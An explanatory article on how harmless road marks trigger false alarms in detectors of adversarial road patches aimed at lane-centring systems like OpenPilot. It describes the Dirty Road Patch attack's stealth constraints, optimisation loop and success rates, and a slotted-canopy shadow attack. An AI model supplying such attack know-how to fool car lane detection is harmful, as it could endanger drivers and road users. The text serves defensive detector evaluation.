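# False alarms from harmless road marks in adversarial patch detectors

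## Lane cameras, adversarial road patches and what counts as a false alarm

An adversarial road patch is a pattern that an attacker computes and lays on the road so that a car's lane-detection network reports wrong lane lines. A patch detector is software that examines the camera images, or the network's response to them, and flags suspected patches. Ordinary roads carry many marks that nobody placed to deceive a camera, such as skid marks, shadows, puddles, repair patches, tar snakes (dark, winding, often glossy lines of sealant that crews pour into pavement cracks) and ghost markings (visible traces of lane lines that crews removed or painted over, or that traffic wore away). Some of these harmless marks resemble an adversarial patch closely enough for a detector to flag them. The false alarm rate depends on the detector and on what counts as a false alarm.

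### From camera frame to steering angle

Automated lane centring steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla, Toyota, Honda and other manufacturers sell versions of it. Most of the experiments below use OpenPilot because its code is open to inspection. OpenPilot is a system from Comma.ai that owners can add to their cars by mounting a dashcam.

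*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides automated lane centering into three steps. The first is lane detection, in which software crops the camera frame to the road area, a neural network outputs points along the left and right lane lines, and a fitting routine turns the points into curves. A controller then calculates a desired path, typically midway between the two lines, and the steering angle needed to follow it. Finally, the system applies that angle as a series of small steering changes, each limited in size.

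OpenPilot's network processes 20 frames a second, and the steering command updates 100 times a second by at most 0.25° each time. One frame can therefore change the steering angle by no more than 1.25°, which at 45 mph (72 km/h) moves the car sideways by about 0.3 millimetres. To push a car out of its lane, a road mark made by an attacker or a road crew has to corrupt the network's output over many consecutive frames.

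### What a patch detector adds

A patch detector runs alongside this process. It gives each frame a score, meant to be high when an adversarial patch is in view, and flags the frame if the score passes a threshold. A flag on a frame with no adversarial patch is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of attack-free items (images, lanes or clips, depending on the test) that the detector flags. If a patch is in view and the score stays below the threshold, the detector has missed an attack. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed attacks. No threshold can eliminate both errors unless the score separates every patch from every harmless mark.

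Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, give a concrete rule of this kind, although theirs watches for wrong driving commands from any cause and not for patches as such. A second model predicts the steering and throttle that the car ought to be using. At each control step the software takes the gap δ between that prediction and OpenPilot's actual command, and updates a running total:

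S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + δ − b)

The allowance b absorbs the small disagreements of normal driving, so the total stays at or near zero when nothing is wrong. When S exceeds a threshold τ, the second model takes over. In an invented example where b is 0.1, τ is 1.0 and the gap stays at 0.3, the total grows by 0.2 a step and crosses the threshold on the sixth step. If the gap lasts only one step, the total reaches 0.2 and then falls back toward zero. Larger values of b or τ make the rule slower to respond to both harmless disagreements and real trouble. In simulation, the rule prevented 40% of the accidents caused by corrupted steering. Chen and colleagues assume that the second model has clean data from an independent sensor, and give no false positive rate.

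Manufacturers may set a detection threshold high to avoid false alarms, as Toyota appears to have done with automatic emergency braking. Sato and colleagues fed a recorded attack into OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and let the car drive into cardboard boxes ten times, and the emergency braking never activated. They inferred from the owner's manual that this was probably because the system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely, which spares drivers needless sudden braking but lets some real collisions happen. They expect the opposite problem from a detector that compares the camera's lane lines with a detailed map. The lines and the map can disagree on a harmless road, and so cause a false alarm, because the car's estimate of its own position is slightly off or the network has made an ordinary mistake.

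### The Dirty Road Patch attack

Harmless marks are a bigger problem when adversarial patches look like ordinary parts of the road. Many patches designed to fool object detectors look outlandish, but the Dirty Road Patch attack, which Sato and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021, deliberately copies the look of a dirty repair patch. In the attack scenario, the attacker prints a pattern on adhesive road patches, dresses as a road worker and lays them when traffic is light.

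Four limits keep the pattern inconspicuous. The base colour of the patch resembles asphalt. The computed pattern may only lighten that base, in shades of grey, because dust and stains on real roads mostly look white. Every point of the patch must stay darker than the painted lane lines. Wherever the patch covers a lane line, the attacker redraws the line exactly as it was. Erasing lane lines would make the attack easier, but the patch would then look less like legitimate road work, and crews would be more likely to remove it.

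These choices remove most of the simple cues a detector might use. The patch has no strange colours and leaves the lane lines in place, so checks for either problem would miss it. A detector could still use the fine structure of the stains and their effect on the network, but a real repair patch with real dirt on it has fine structure too. A tar snake resembles the adversarial patch less in brightness, since it is darker than the road around it, though a detector that measures contrast or texture without regard to sign may not benefit from the difference.

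To compute the pattern, the attacker starts from a camera recording of the target stretch of road. Software pastes a trial patch into a bird's-eye view of each frame, runs the lane-centring system on the result, simulates how the car would move, and shifts the next frame to match the car's new position. It then adjusts the pattern to bend the system's desired path further to one side, and repeats the cycle until the simulated car strays far enough. Accounting for the car's drift between frames greatly raised the success rate. With 36 metres of road, the method succeeded every time, while a pattern optimised for a single frame succeeded in 50% of scenarios and the best straight white line in about 54%. With 12 metres, the rates were 66%, 0% and 2.5% respectively. A short false lane line, even one chosen by exhaustive search, seldom moved this system when genuine lines were also in view.

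The main test used 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. Each clip had one attack to the left and one to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 metres wide, broader than a standard 3.6-metre highway lane, and 24 to 36 metres long. An attack succeeded if the car drifted far enough sideways to touch the lane line (0.735 metres on a highway, 0.285 metres on a local road) within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for a driver's reaction time. The faintest of three pattern strengths succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and the two stronger ones in all of them, taking about 0.9 seconds on average.

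All 80 scenarios were simulations on altered footage. Sato and colleagues also printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them. The steering command was 24.5° to the left with the patch and 0.9° to the right without it. With the patch, it was still at least 20° in light as dim as 15 lux. The Camry experiment used a real car, but the wrong lane output came from a file instead of a patch. Nobody drove a car over a full-size patch, and Sato and colleagues list this as a limitation.

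A companion study, described most fully in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper by Sato, Shen and colleagues for a security workshop in February 2021, tested whether people would notice the attack. The researchers recruited 100 people with driving experience through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them the survey was about road surface patterns, without mentioning attacks. Participants imagined riding with lane centring switched on and looked at still images of the road ahead, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the attack would succeed. For each image, they said whether they would take over the driving. The control was a clean repair patch without any pattern.

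At 3 and 2.5 seconds, when a driver could still react in time, fewer than 15% would have taken over for either of the two fainter patches, about the same share as for the clean repair patch. For the strongest pattern, fewer than 20% would have taken over at those moments and fewer than 25% at 1 second. The shares rose as the patterned patches came closer, so the similarity to the clean patch applies to the earlier images. The researchers excluded anyone who wanted to take over on the bare road, which skews the sample towards people who trust the technology, and the images came from one local road. Even in this sample, a minority would have taken over on seeing the clean repair patch, which is a human false alarm.

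### What later work found on newer systems

The main test used the lane-detection model from OpenPilot v0.7.0, which Comma.ai released in December 2019. Patches that the researchers computed separately for two older versions succeeded at least 90% of the time, but the evidence on newer software is less complete.

Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, tested the attack on four openly available lane detectors of different designs, each paired with OpenPilot v0.7.0's steering logic. In 40 simulated highway scenarios, the car drifted at least 0.735 metres left or right in 78% to 98% of runs, depending on the detector. All four detectors were therefore vulnerable, though every test used the same steering logic from 2019.

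The most direct result on a later version of OpenPilot comes from *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), which used sunlight instead of a printed patch. A canopy with two long slots cast two bright strips inside its shadow. On a marked-out test area, a Honda Civic running OpenPilot v0.9.5 followed the strips as if they were lane lines and hit cardboard barriers. Chen and colleagues tested v0.9.7, the newest version in this group of studies, but they added a 3% error directly to the network's road-curvature output and used no patch image. Without intervention, every such run ended in a lane departure or a side collision. Simulated drivers with a 2.5-second reaction time, helped by the car's safety features, prevented at most about half of these outcomes. The results are good evidence of how v0.9.7 responds to a wrong output, but they don't show that a patch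 could produce one.

Other recent attacks have different targets. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) targets the estimated distance to the car ahead. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests physical patches on newer systems that plan the whole trajectory with one network. In its simulations, the cars never left the road, and the main harm was frontal collisions. This evidence leaves open whether a printed road patch would steer a car running current software. A detector tuned to the 2019 attack would still encounter tar snakes and repair patches on every drive.

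### Defining a false alarm

A detector can be right or wrong about whether an adversarial patch is on the road and, separately, about whether the lane output is wrong. The possible answers to these two questions combine into four situations in which an alarm might sound.

| | Lane output corrupted | Lane output intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial patch present** | Working attack. The alarm is correct; silence is a missed attack. | Failed attack. The alarm is correct about the patch, though the car is in no danger from it. |
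| **No adversarial patch** | Harmless mark that misleads the car. The alarm is false about an attack and correct about the lane reading. | Harmless mark without effect. The alarm is false on both counts. |

In the rest of this text, a false alarm is an alarm event with no adversarial patch present, which covers both cells of the bottom row. An alarm event is one continuous run of flagged frames caused by the same mark, counted once. For example, a car at 65 mph (about 29 metres a second) takes 1.2 seconds to cross a 36-metre repair patch, during which a camera running at 20 frames a second captures about 25 images. A detector that flags them all has produced 25 false positives but only one false alarm. A false alarm may not produce a driver alert, meaning a sound, vibration or message that reaches the driver, because the car may only log the event.

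The columns are harder to define. Lane-detection contests commonly count a predicted point on a lane line as wrong when it lies more than 20 pixels from the true line. Sato and Chen object that a car can stay centred even when the detected lines are further off than that, as long as they run parallel to the real ones. It seems better to call the output corrupted when the path computed from it would carry the car to the edge of its lane if nobody intervened. Under that rule, a slightly crooked line counts as intact. So does the result for a single bright strip in the shadow study's simulation, where the network mistook the strip for a lane marking but the car soon returned to following the real lines or the kerb. Only a pair of strips sent the car off course.

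The rule is harder to apply to marks on a real road. A tester can run the same clip with and without a simulated patch and compare the two paths, but no recording exists of the same stretch of road on the same day without its tar snake. The tester has to compare the car's path with a map or with the path a human driver took. Sato and Chen used the human driver's path for their attack-free clips and found the simulated car more than 0.735 metres from it in 5% to 30% of them, depending on the lane detector. Part of that gap comes from errors in the simulated motion and from drivers who did not keep to the middle of the lane. The bottom-left cell therefore probably contains some cases, but fewer than these figures suggest.

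### Four hard cases

The simplest case, which is a false alarm under any definition, is when the detector flags a tar snake (a line of sealant over a crack) that doesn't affect the car's driving. The car still detects the lane lines correctly and plans a path down the middle of the lane.

Whether an alarm is false is contested when the car follows a tar snake. Suppose the network mistakes the sealant for a lane line, the path bends towards it, and the detector raises an alarm. This alarm is arguably a success, because the driver has to take the wheel whether the misleading line came from an attacker or a road crew, and may have no other warning. In the Camry experiment, the lane departure warning stayed silent in all ten trials because it used the same corrupted lane lines as the steering. Sato and colleagues, in their workshop paper, plan a similar system that would detect cracks or dirty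 patterns and warn the driver "if such patterns can mislead ALC systems" (ALC is automated lane centring). By that standard, an alarm for the tar snake is justified if it comes at least 2.5 seconds before the trouble.

An alarm from a patch detector is meant to indicate that somebody has tampered with the road. A car maker that acts on it might report the location to the police or switch off lane centring for every customer on that route, and both would be mistakes if the mark were only a line of sealant. Some cases differ only in intention. Sunlight through a canopy that someone slotted to fool cars could put the same strips on the road as sunlight through an ordinary garden fence. In testing, if an alarm counts as correct whenever the lane output is wrong, a developer can go back over poor results and excuse false alarms one by one. The detector will also seem to improve on badly kept roads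 merely because lane detection is worse there.

Both arguments hold, because one treats the software as a patch detector and the other treats it as a monitor of the lane reading, so it is sensible to keep two counts. Suppose a test drive past only harmless marks produces ten alarms, and in three of them the path was heading out of the lane. As a patch detector, the software has raised ten false alarms. As a monitor, it has raised seven false alarms and given three correct warnings. Judging it as a monitor would also require the number of times the path went wrong without an alarm, which a test built around attacks is unlikely to record. A single figure of seven or ten cannot be compared with other results unless it is clear which count was used.

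An ordinary repair patch is also awkward, because the Dirty Road Patch imitates it down to the asphalt colour and stains, and because people put both on the road deliberately. If the car drives over the repair normally, an alarm is false on both counts, though the confusion is understandable. But a real repair can cover a lane line without redrawing it, which the attacker takes care to avoid. If the lane output then fails, the repair belongs with the tar snake that the car follows, and its alarm goes into both counts the way the tar snake's does.

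The last case is an adversarial patch that fails, which often happens when conditions differ from those the attacker planned for. Patches computed for one OpenPilot version worked on another 63% of the time on average. When Sato and colleagues replaced the full patch with only six small pieces, the success rate fell to 76%. An alarm at a failed patch is not a false alarm, since the patch is there and someone ought to remove it. If the alarm sounds in the cabin, though, it is arguably a nuisance alarm, because it is correct by the system's own rule but of little use to the driver. A monitor that checks the lane reading should not raise an alarm here, and a test that counts this as a missed attack will understate the monitor's performance. Tests of detectors on adversarial patches therefore need to record whether each patch worked.

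## Harmless marks on the road and what they do to lane cameras

A patch detector has to tolerate six main kinds of harmless marks: tar snakes, skid marks, shadows, puddles and wet glare, worn or ghost markings, and repair patches. Several change from dark to bright when the sun drops or the road gets wet, so the same mark can look different to a camera from one hour to the next.

### Six kinds of mark compared

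The sizes and lifetimes in the table are rough estimates based on general road practice, not survey measurements. They vary a good deal with climate, traffic and local repair methods.

| Mark | Cause | Usual size and shape | Contrast with dry asphalt | Texture | Lifetime | Effect of sun and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tar snake | Crews pour sealant into a crack | Winding line 5–10 cm wide; a few metres long across a lane, up to hundreds of metres along it | Black when new, dark grey later | Smooth, with sharp edges | Several years | Shines in low sun; stands out less on wet asphalt |
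| Skid mark | A sliding tyre leaves rubber or smears the binder | One or two bands 15–25 cm wide, up to tens of metres long | Dark, fading at the ends | Asphalt grain shows through | Weeks to months | Water hides much of it |
| Shadow | An object blocks the sun | Any size; long and thin from poles, rails and wires | Dark, strongest under a clear sky | Same grain as the road around it | Minutes to hours, returning on clear days | Lengthens as the sun sinks; disappears under cloud |
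| Puddle or wet glare | Rain collects in dips and wheel ruts | Irregular pools, or strips along the ruts | Dark or very bright, depending on the reflection | Very smooth | Minutes to about a day | Low sun and headlights turn it white |
| Worn or ghost marking | Traffic wears paint away, or crews remove or cover it | Straight line 10–15 cm wide, solid or broken | Faint, lighter or darker than the road | Patchy paint or a shallow groove | Months to years | Low sun can bring out a groove; water can hide paint |
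| Repair patch | Crews replace or cover damaged asphalt | Rectangle, from under a metre to a full lane wide | Darker when new, close to the road later | Finer or coarser than the old surface, with a seam | Years | A sealed seam shines in low sun |

A tar snake's gloss may matter more to a lane camera than its colour. Rough asphalt scatters light in all directions, while smooth sealant reflects low sunlight towards an oncoming car, so a camera facing the sun can record a black line as a white one. If the sealed crack runs along the road, as it often does at the joint between two strips of paving, the sealant then has roughly the colour, width and direction of a painted lane line.

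Skid marks often run along the road too, but the two tyres of one axle leave bands about 1.5 metres apart, less than half the width of a 3.6-metre highway lane. Software that checks the spacing between lines can therefore reject the pair. The check is less useful for a single band close to the real line, or for a mark that curves across the line where a driver lost control.

A shadow darkens the asphalt but leaves its grain unchanged. Because the sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, a shadow's edge blurs by nearly 1 centimetre for every metre between the object and the road. A guard rail close to the road casts a shadow with a sharp edge. A power line 2 centimetres thick and 8 metres away casts a faint band roughly 10 centimetres wide, about the width of a painted line. Shadows lengthen as the sun gets lower. With the sun directly to the side, a rail 1 metre high casts a shadow 1 metre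 long when the sun is at 45° and 5.7 metres long when it is at 10°, which is more than the width of a highway lane.

Water can hide a real lane line and create a false one at the same time. It collects in wheel ruts, forming long strips parallel to the lane. These strips look dark when they reflect trees and nearly white when they reflect the sky.

Ghost markings are probably the hardest of the six to reject by shape, because they are old lane lines with the right width and direction but an outdated position. Where crews have ground off the old paint, low sunlight can make the groove more visible than the new line beside it.

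A repair patch has straight edges, often parallel to the lane, where the brightness of the road changes. The Dirty Road Patch attack imitates these patches, so a detector that ignored everything resembling a repair would also miss the attack.

### How many marks a car passes

None of the camera studies below gives a usable count per kilometre for any of the six marks, for any road type or country. Anyone using these studies to calculate false alarms per kilometre has to assume the number of marks.

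Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a rough ranking of hazards in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, using a "danger level" that combined American and British crash records, the frequency of each hazard in three lane datasets, and failure rates from OpenPilot logs. They used the ranking to choose which hazards to simulate. It doesn't give the number of marks per kilometre, and it is weak for cracks and repairs because the paper lists road damage as missing from all three datasets.

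Road agencies hold records that could help, because they survey the condition of pavements and pay for sealing and patching. But they tend to record this work in metres, square metres or tonnes, and converting those figures into a number of marks requires a counting rule. For example, if sealed cracks cross a lane every 20 metres, there are 50 marks per kilometre. A single sealed joint running the whole kilometre is one mark, although it contains more than five times the length of sealant. The joint would stay in view all the way and could cause one very long alarm event or dozens of short ones. Image datasets of road damage are collected to train software to find damage, so the collectors may favour damaged roads, and the share of images with a crack would then overstate how often a driver meets one.

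Tar snakes, repair patches and ghost markings stay in place, so someone could count them on a given road in a single pass with a camera. Counting skid marks would take repeated visits. A count of shadows or puddles means little without a record of the hour, season and weather.

### Seven lane detectors on simulated marks

LanEvil++, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, contains 94 scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It covers 14 types of what they call environmental illusions, in four categories:

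- Road damage covers cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails.
- Shadows fall from streetlights, fences, rails and wires.
- Reflections come from sunlight, streetlights and other vehicles.
- Traffic obstruction means pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles that hide the lines.

Each type has five levels of severity, and clean versions of the scenes allow a comparison.

The categories only partly match the six kinds of mark. Some of the simulated repairs are close to tar snakes, forming lines that resemble lane markings, and the sunlight reflections include wet roads after rain. No category covers ghost markings. The road damage category includes guard rails, although they stand beside the road and a detector that checks only the surface would not encounter them.

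Several of the shadow scenes produce bright false lines as well as dark ones. Sunlight through a railing or between two wires can leave lit strips with the shape and colour of white painted lines. The slotted-canopy attack on the Honda Civic relied on the same effect. For the reflections, Zhang and colleagues used white and yellow streetlights because lane lines have those colours.

They trained seven lane detectors, covering five designs, on 40,000 clean simulated images and tested them on 50,292 others. Accuracy is the share of true lane points predicted to within the usual 20 pixels. The F1 score measures detection of whole lines. A line counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct, and both missed and falsely detected lines lower the score. The table shows the seven detectors' average losses in each category.

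| Category | Test images with the illusion | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Average loss of F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2,600 | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| Traffic obstruction | 10,000 | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Shadow | 6,441 | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflection | 17,000 | 6.95 | 13.39 |

Road damage reduced accuracy and F1 score the least. Shadows reduced accuracy the most, while reflections reduced the F1 score slightly more than shadows did. On road damage, the detector SCNN lost 0.84 points and the detector GANet lost 4.01, but SCNN's accuracy on the clean scenes was only 72%, against 89% for GANet.

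Across all four categories, accuracy fell by an average of 2.51 points at the lowest severity level and 19.07 points at the highest, where the F1 score fell by 33.89. These figures combine the categories, so the loss from the worst cracks or tyre marks alone could be well above or below 19 points.

Marks on real roads often occur together, such as a sealed crack under the shadow of a fence. Two marks together seem to reduce accuracy more than one does, but not twice as much. In a small trial with 100 images for each pair of categories, road damage combined with shadow cut GANet's accuracy from 82.1% to 73.0%. That loss of 9.1 points is less than the sum of GANet's separate losses for the two categories, 13.6 points, though those were measured on different images.

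These results probably overstate a commercial system's losses in one respect, because the training images contained none of the simulated illusions, whereas a manufacturer's training footage is likely to include plenty of cracks and shadows. Sato and Chen's objection to the 20-pixel rule also applies here, since a loss of accuracy need not cause a steering error. But a small average loss can hide a few images in which the lane detector missed a line completely. The benchmark did not include a patch detector, so it shows how much marks disturb the lane output but not whether they would trigger an alarm.

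Zhang and colleagues also tested four driving models that combine images with language and answer questions about the scene. The order changed for these models, with shadows lowering the average score by only 0.56 points, road damage by about 1.2, and traffic obstruction by 3.51. The score is ChatGPT's rating of how well an answer matches the expected one. A model can describe a shadowed road correctly without locating its lane lines precisely, so the small drop for shadows is weak evidence that such models would steer better past them.

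### From simulated drives to real photographs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the marks affected steering by connecting OpenPilot to eight of the scenes, two from each category, and running each one five times with a speed limit of 45 mph. They counted a deviation of more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds as a failure, the same limits Sato and colleagues used on local roads. In the road damage scenes, 92.31% of frames led to a failure, and in the tyre mark scene, the car hit a wall.

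OpenPilot's 92.31% failure rate looks far worse than a loss of 2.59 points in accuracy, but the paper gives no matching figure for the clean scenes, so it is unclear how many of the failures the marks caused. The comparison is available for LMDrive, a driving system based on a language model, which failed 77.5% of the time with illusions and 11.25% without them. Each run also began only 5 to 10 metres before the affected stretch. At 45 mph a car covers that distance in half a second or less, so the software had little time to settle on the real lane lines. The OpenPilot result shows that tyre marks can lead to a crash in simulation, but 92.31% is not a failure rate for cracked roads.

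The same paper's physical tests used small robots on a model road, with lamps for the shadows and textured patches for the road damage. A JetBot, which moved at 0.2 metres a second and made a steering decision every half second, completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A second robot, running language-based software, completed 23 of 40 without them and 4 of 40 with them. The differences are large, but a robot that chooses between left, right and straight ahead twice a second has much less chance to correct an error than a car that updates its steering 100 times a second.

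An earlier version of the benchmark offers better evidence about real roads. For *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drove a car with a fixed camera over highways and urban routes in different weather and at different times of day. They picked out 1,400 images showing the 14 illusions and compared them with normal frames. A detector called LaneATT, trained on real highway images, lost 7.48 points of accuracy on road damage, 13.55 on shadows and 12.84 on reflections. As in simulation, shadows reduced accuracy more than road damage did, but the losses were larger. The loss on road damage was about three times that of a smaller version of LaneATT in the simulator.

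The researchers selected these images for their visible illusions, so the losses describe bad stretches of road, not an average kilometre. The paper doesn't report how many frames or kilometres they searched to find the 1,400, so readers can't use it to make even a rough estimate of how often such images occur. The researchers also ran Apollo, Baidu's driving software, on eight simulated scenes, and it stopped in six. In a real car with driving assistance switched on, they saw noticeable steering deviations among shadows, but they couldn't publish details because of a confidentiality agreement over the unreleased model.

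In a test with 100 participants, the simulated images scored 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness, close to the 3.98 for real photographs. LaneATT was more sensitive to the difference. After training on real images from the TuSimple dataset, it had an F1 score of 48.34 on the simulated test set, which rose to 62.92 after further training on simulated images. Zhang and colleagues consider the gap comparatively small, but they accept that simulated illusions may differ from real ones in texture, scale and lighting. A patch detector that measures fine texture could therefore have quite a different false positive rate on LanEvil++ images than on a real road.

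### What the common lane datasets leave out

Researchers usually test lane detectors on a few public image collections, and they often measure a patch detector's false positive rate on similar data. Zhang and colleagues compared eight earlier lane datasets and found that seven do not cover road damage and the eighth, VIL-100, partly covers it. The seven include TuSimple, which focuses on highways; CULane, which has more than 130,000 images; and BDD100K, which spans many kinds of light and weather. TuSimple and BDD100K also have no categories for shadows or reflections, while CULane partly covers both.

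Although about 72% of the images in the CULane dataset show hard conditions such as heavy traffic or dazzling light, these conditions don't test how a lane detector handles sealant or skid marks. Datasets of this size almost certainly contain some sealed cracks by chance, but without labels for them, nobody can calculate a separate false positive rate for those images.

A low false positive rate on such data can be misleading because the rate depends on the mix of images. In an invented example, a patch detector flags half of all images that contain a tar snake and 1% of all others. If 2% of the test images contain a tar snake, the overall false positive rate is about 2%. On an old road where 40% of the images contain one, the same detector's rate is about 21%, roughly ten times as high.

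The same gap can affect the threshold. A developer who raises the threshold until only 1% of the test images cause a false positive has adjusted it to mostly clean asphalt. If tar snakes score higher than clean asphalt, the detector will flag more than 1% of images from a badly cracked road, and the original test can't show how many more. For detectors that react to cracks, sealant and patches, false positive rates from these datasets are more likely to be too low than too high. The rates could be too high for a detector that reacts mainly to traffic or glare, since CULane may contain more of both than a quiet rural road.

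### What manuals and road tests say about production cars

Car makers warn owners about most of the six marks. Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings* lists conditions in which Autosteer, the company's lane-centring feature, is particularly unlikely to work as intended, including worn lane markings, visible previous markings, strong shadows on the markings, and "pavement seams or other high-contrast lines" in the road surface. A tar snake fits the last description. Honda's *Road Departure Mitigation System Limitations* lists shadows parallel to the lane lines, old markings, markings that are faint or multiple because of road repairs, puddles, and strong light reflected onto the road. Neither page mentions skid marks by name. The lists confirm that the manufacturers know of these problems, but they don't show how often the problems occur, and companies have legal reasons to make such lists long.

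Road tests have concentrated on the painted lines and their condition. In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) tested four 2022 car models at 37 sites around Minneapolis for the Minnesota Department of Transportation. Three of the models could steer themselves, and the researchers intervened only to keep the systems active or avoid danger. Turn bays and ramps caused most of the unwanted behaviour. Where the markings were poor, the systems sometimes lost track of them, both by day and by night. On two stretches of I-35W, a Toyota RAV4 had trouble detecting the lines throughout and the driver had to steer, while a Ford Explorer and a Tesla Model Y drove normally.

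At one site on the I-94 highway, the Tesla and the RAV4 followed an edge line towards barriers when they should have crossed a broken line and kept right. At large intersections, some cars reacted to dotted lines meant for turning traffic from a side road. This paint was intact and in its proper place, but it did not apply to the car's path. A clear ghost marking creates much the same problem for the camera, so these cases make it plausible that production cars would follow one. Pike and colleagues expect wider lane lines to help where ghost markings, pavement joints or glare give the camera conflicting signals. That is a judgement rather than a measured result, though in separate tests in Texas they found that tracking was always worse in sun glare.

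One finding suggests that dark marks can sometimes help lane cameras. Some road agencies paint a black stripe after each white dash to make the dashes stand out on pale concrete, and a commercial Mobileye camera detected these lines with significantly higher confidence than plain white ones. The effect of a dark band therefore depends on where it lies. A band just after a white dash increases the contrast at the end of the dash, while a long tar snake beside the line gives the camera a second edge to follow.

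In *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the largest collection of driving data from production cars, with more than 280 hours from over 60 models, most of it recorded in Florida. They looked for moments when the car strayed more than 0.25 metres from the lane centre or the system switched itself off. The most important factors were again faded lines and low contrast between line and pavement, along with sharp curves. In one case, with white lines on pale pavement, a car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a large truck was passing on that side.

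This does not show that tar snakes and skid marks rarely matter. Wang and colleagues' failure-prediction model has categories for lane markings, lighting, weather and surface quality, but none for sealant or tyre marks, so a failure at a tar snake could appear only under a broader category such as surface quality. Their recordings include video aligned with the car's control data and could help researchers count harmless marks, but somebody would first have to label the marks.

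Evidence about water on the road is similarly indirect. For *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), the American motoring organisation AAA tested four crossovers on a closed course. In simulated rain, the cars crossed a lane marker in 69% of the lane-keeping runs, even though the markers were well defined. Bugs and dirt on the windscreen did not impair lane keeping. A nozzle simulated the rain by spraying the windscreen in front of the camera, so the result reflects water on the glass, not puddles or glare on the road.

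Direct reports of cars reacting to tar lines and skid marks come almost entirely from owners on the internet. In an undated forum thread, *Autopilot Weaves in lanes with tar road repairs*, the owner of a Tesla Model S describes a daily commute past long cracks beside the lane marking, sealed with wavy lines of tar. The car wove back and forth, as if switching between the white line and the tar. Another owner says his car treated black tar lines and the joint between two sections of asphalt as lane dividers. A third describes a car that followed half-erased temporary lines towards a barrier.

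Some newer anecdotes describe cars that avoid the marks. On a forum for Tesla Cybertruck owners, Kenneth K. writes that his vehicle jolts at long skid marks, and another member reports that his avoided a long tar patch near Mammoth Lakes, California. An unverified reader comment from March 2026, under a Torque News article by Aregay, describes a Model Y that swerved over the white line at 65 mph to avoid black skid marks while using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance. Torque News also relays a post about a Tesla that avoided either the shadow of power lines or a bicycle lane marking. The driver had never seen this happen before.

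These anecdotes can't show how often the problem occurs, since owners have no reason to post when their cars drive past tar snakes normally. They do suggest two ways a harmless mark might move a car. In the older thread, the software apparently mistook the tar for a lane line. In the newer accounts, it may have detected the lane correctly but treated the mark as an obstacle. The Cybertruck owner who saw the tar patch suspects a side effect of Tesla's work on avoiding potholes. A monitor that checks only the detected lane lines could catch the first kind of error but would miss the second.

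## Detectors that measure image texture: entropy, gradients and fine detail

The simplest patch detectors measure the texture of the camera image without checking how the lane-detection network responds to it. They assume that an adversarial patch has more shades, sharper edges or finer detail than its surroundings. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023), for example, describe patches as high-entropy regions with many edges and details, and use edge detection to find them. Any harmless mark with the same kind of texture can cause a false positive. Researchers have tested the detectors below on photographs of people and everyday objects, so the detectors' formulas are the main guide to how they would treat a tar snake or a shadow.

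### From one window to a flagged frame

Most of these detectors follow the same four steps:

1. The software places a small square window, for example 50 pixels wide, over one corner of the image and slides it along until it has covered the whole picture.
2. At each position, it computes one number from the pixels inside the window.
3. It marks the window if the number exceeds a threshold.
4. It joins neighbouring marked windows into regions and discards isolated ones. If a large enough region remains, the detector flags the frame.

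The last step matters because an image contains many windows. If 2.3% of clean windows exceed the threshold, a clean image with 200 windows will contain about five marked ones on average, and a detector that reacted to a single marked window would flag nearly every frame. Requiring a cluster removes most of these chance results. It is less effective against a shadow edge or a tar snake, which can put a whole row of neighbouring windows over the threshold.

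The same road surface also has less texture in the image far from the car than close to it, because each pixel covers more road. For a camera 1.2 metres above the road with a focal length of 900 pixels, one pixel covers about 1 centimetre across the road and 9 centimetres along it at a distance of 10 metres. At 20 metres, it covers about 2 centimetres across and 37 centimetres along. At that distance, a tar snake 5 centimetres wide is about two pixels wide if it runs along the lane, but if it crosses the lane, it is thinner than a pixel and blends into the asphalt. The grain of the asphalt also blurs with distance.

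### The entropy of asphalt, sealant and shadow

Entropy measures, in bits, how widely the pixel values in a window are spread. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where the sum runs over all the grey levels in the window. Camera images usually have 256 levels. A window with only one shade has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window in which all 256 levels are equally common has 8 bits.

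The table applies the formula to three road windows. It is an illustration with invented grey levels, not a measurement.

| Window | Grey levels, equally common within each surface | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt only | 32 | 5 bits |
| Half asphalt, half smooth sealant | 32 for the asphalt, 8 others for the sealant | 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 bits |
| Half sunlit asphalt, half shaded asphalt | 32 in the sun, 32 others in the shade | 1 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 6 bits |

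In the two mixed windows, the first term, 1 bit, comes from the even split between the surfaces. The other two terms are half of each surface's own entropy, which is 5 bits for asphalt and 3 bits for sealant. With a threshold of 5.6 bits, the detector would mark the shadow but not the tar snake, although a driver would probably find the tar snake stranger.

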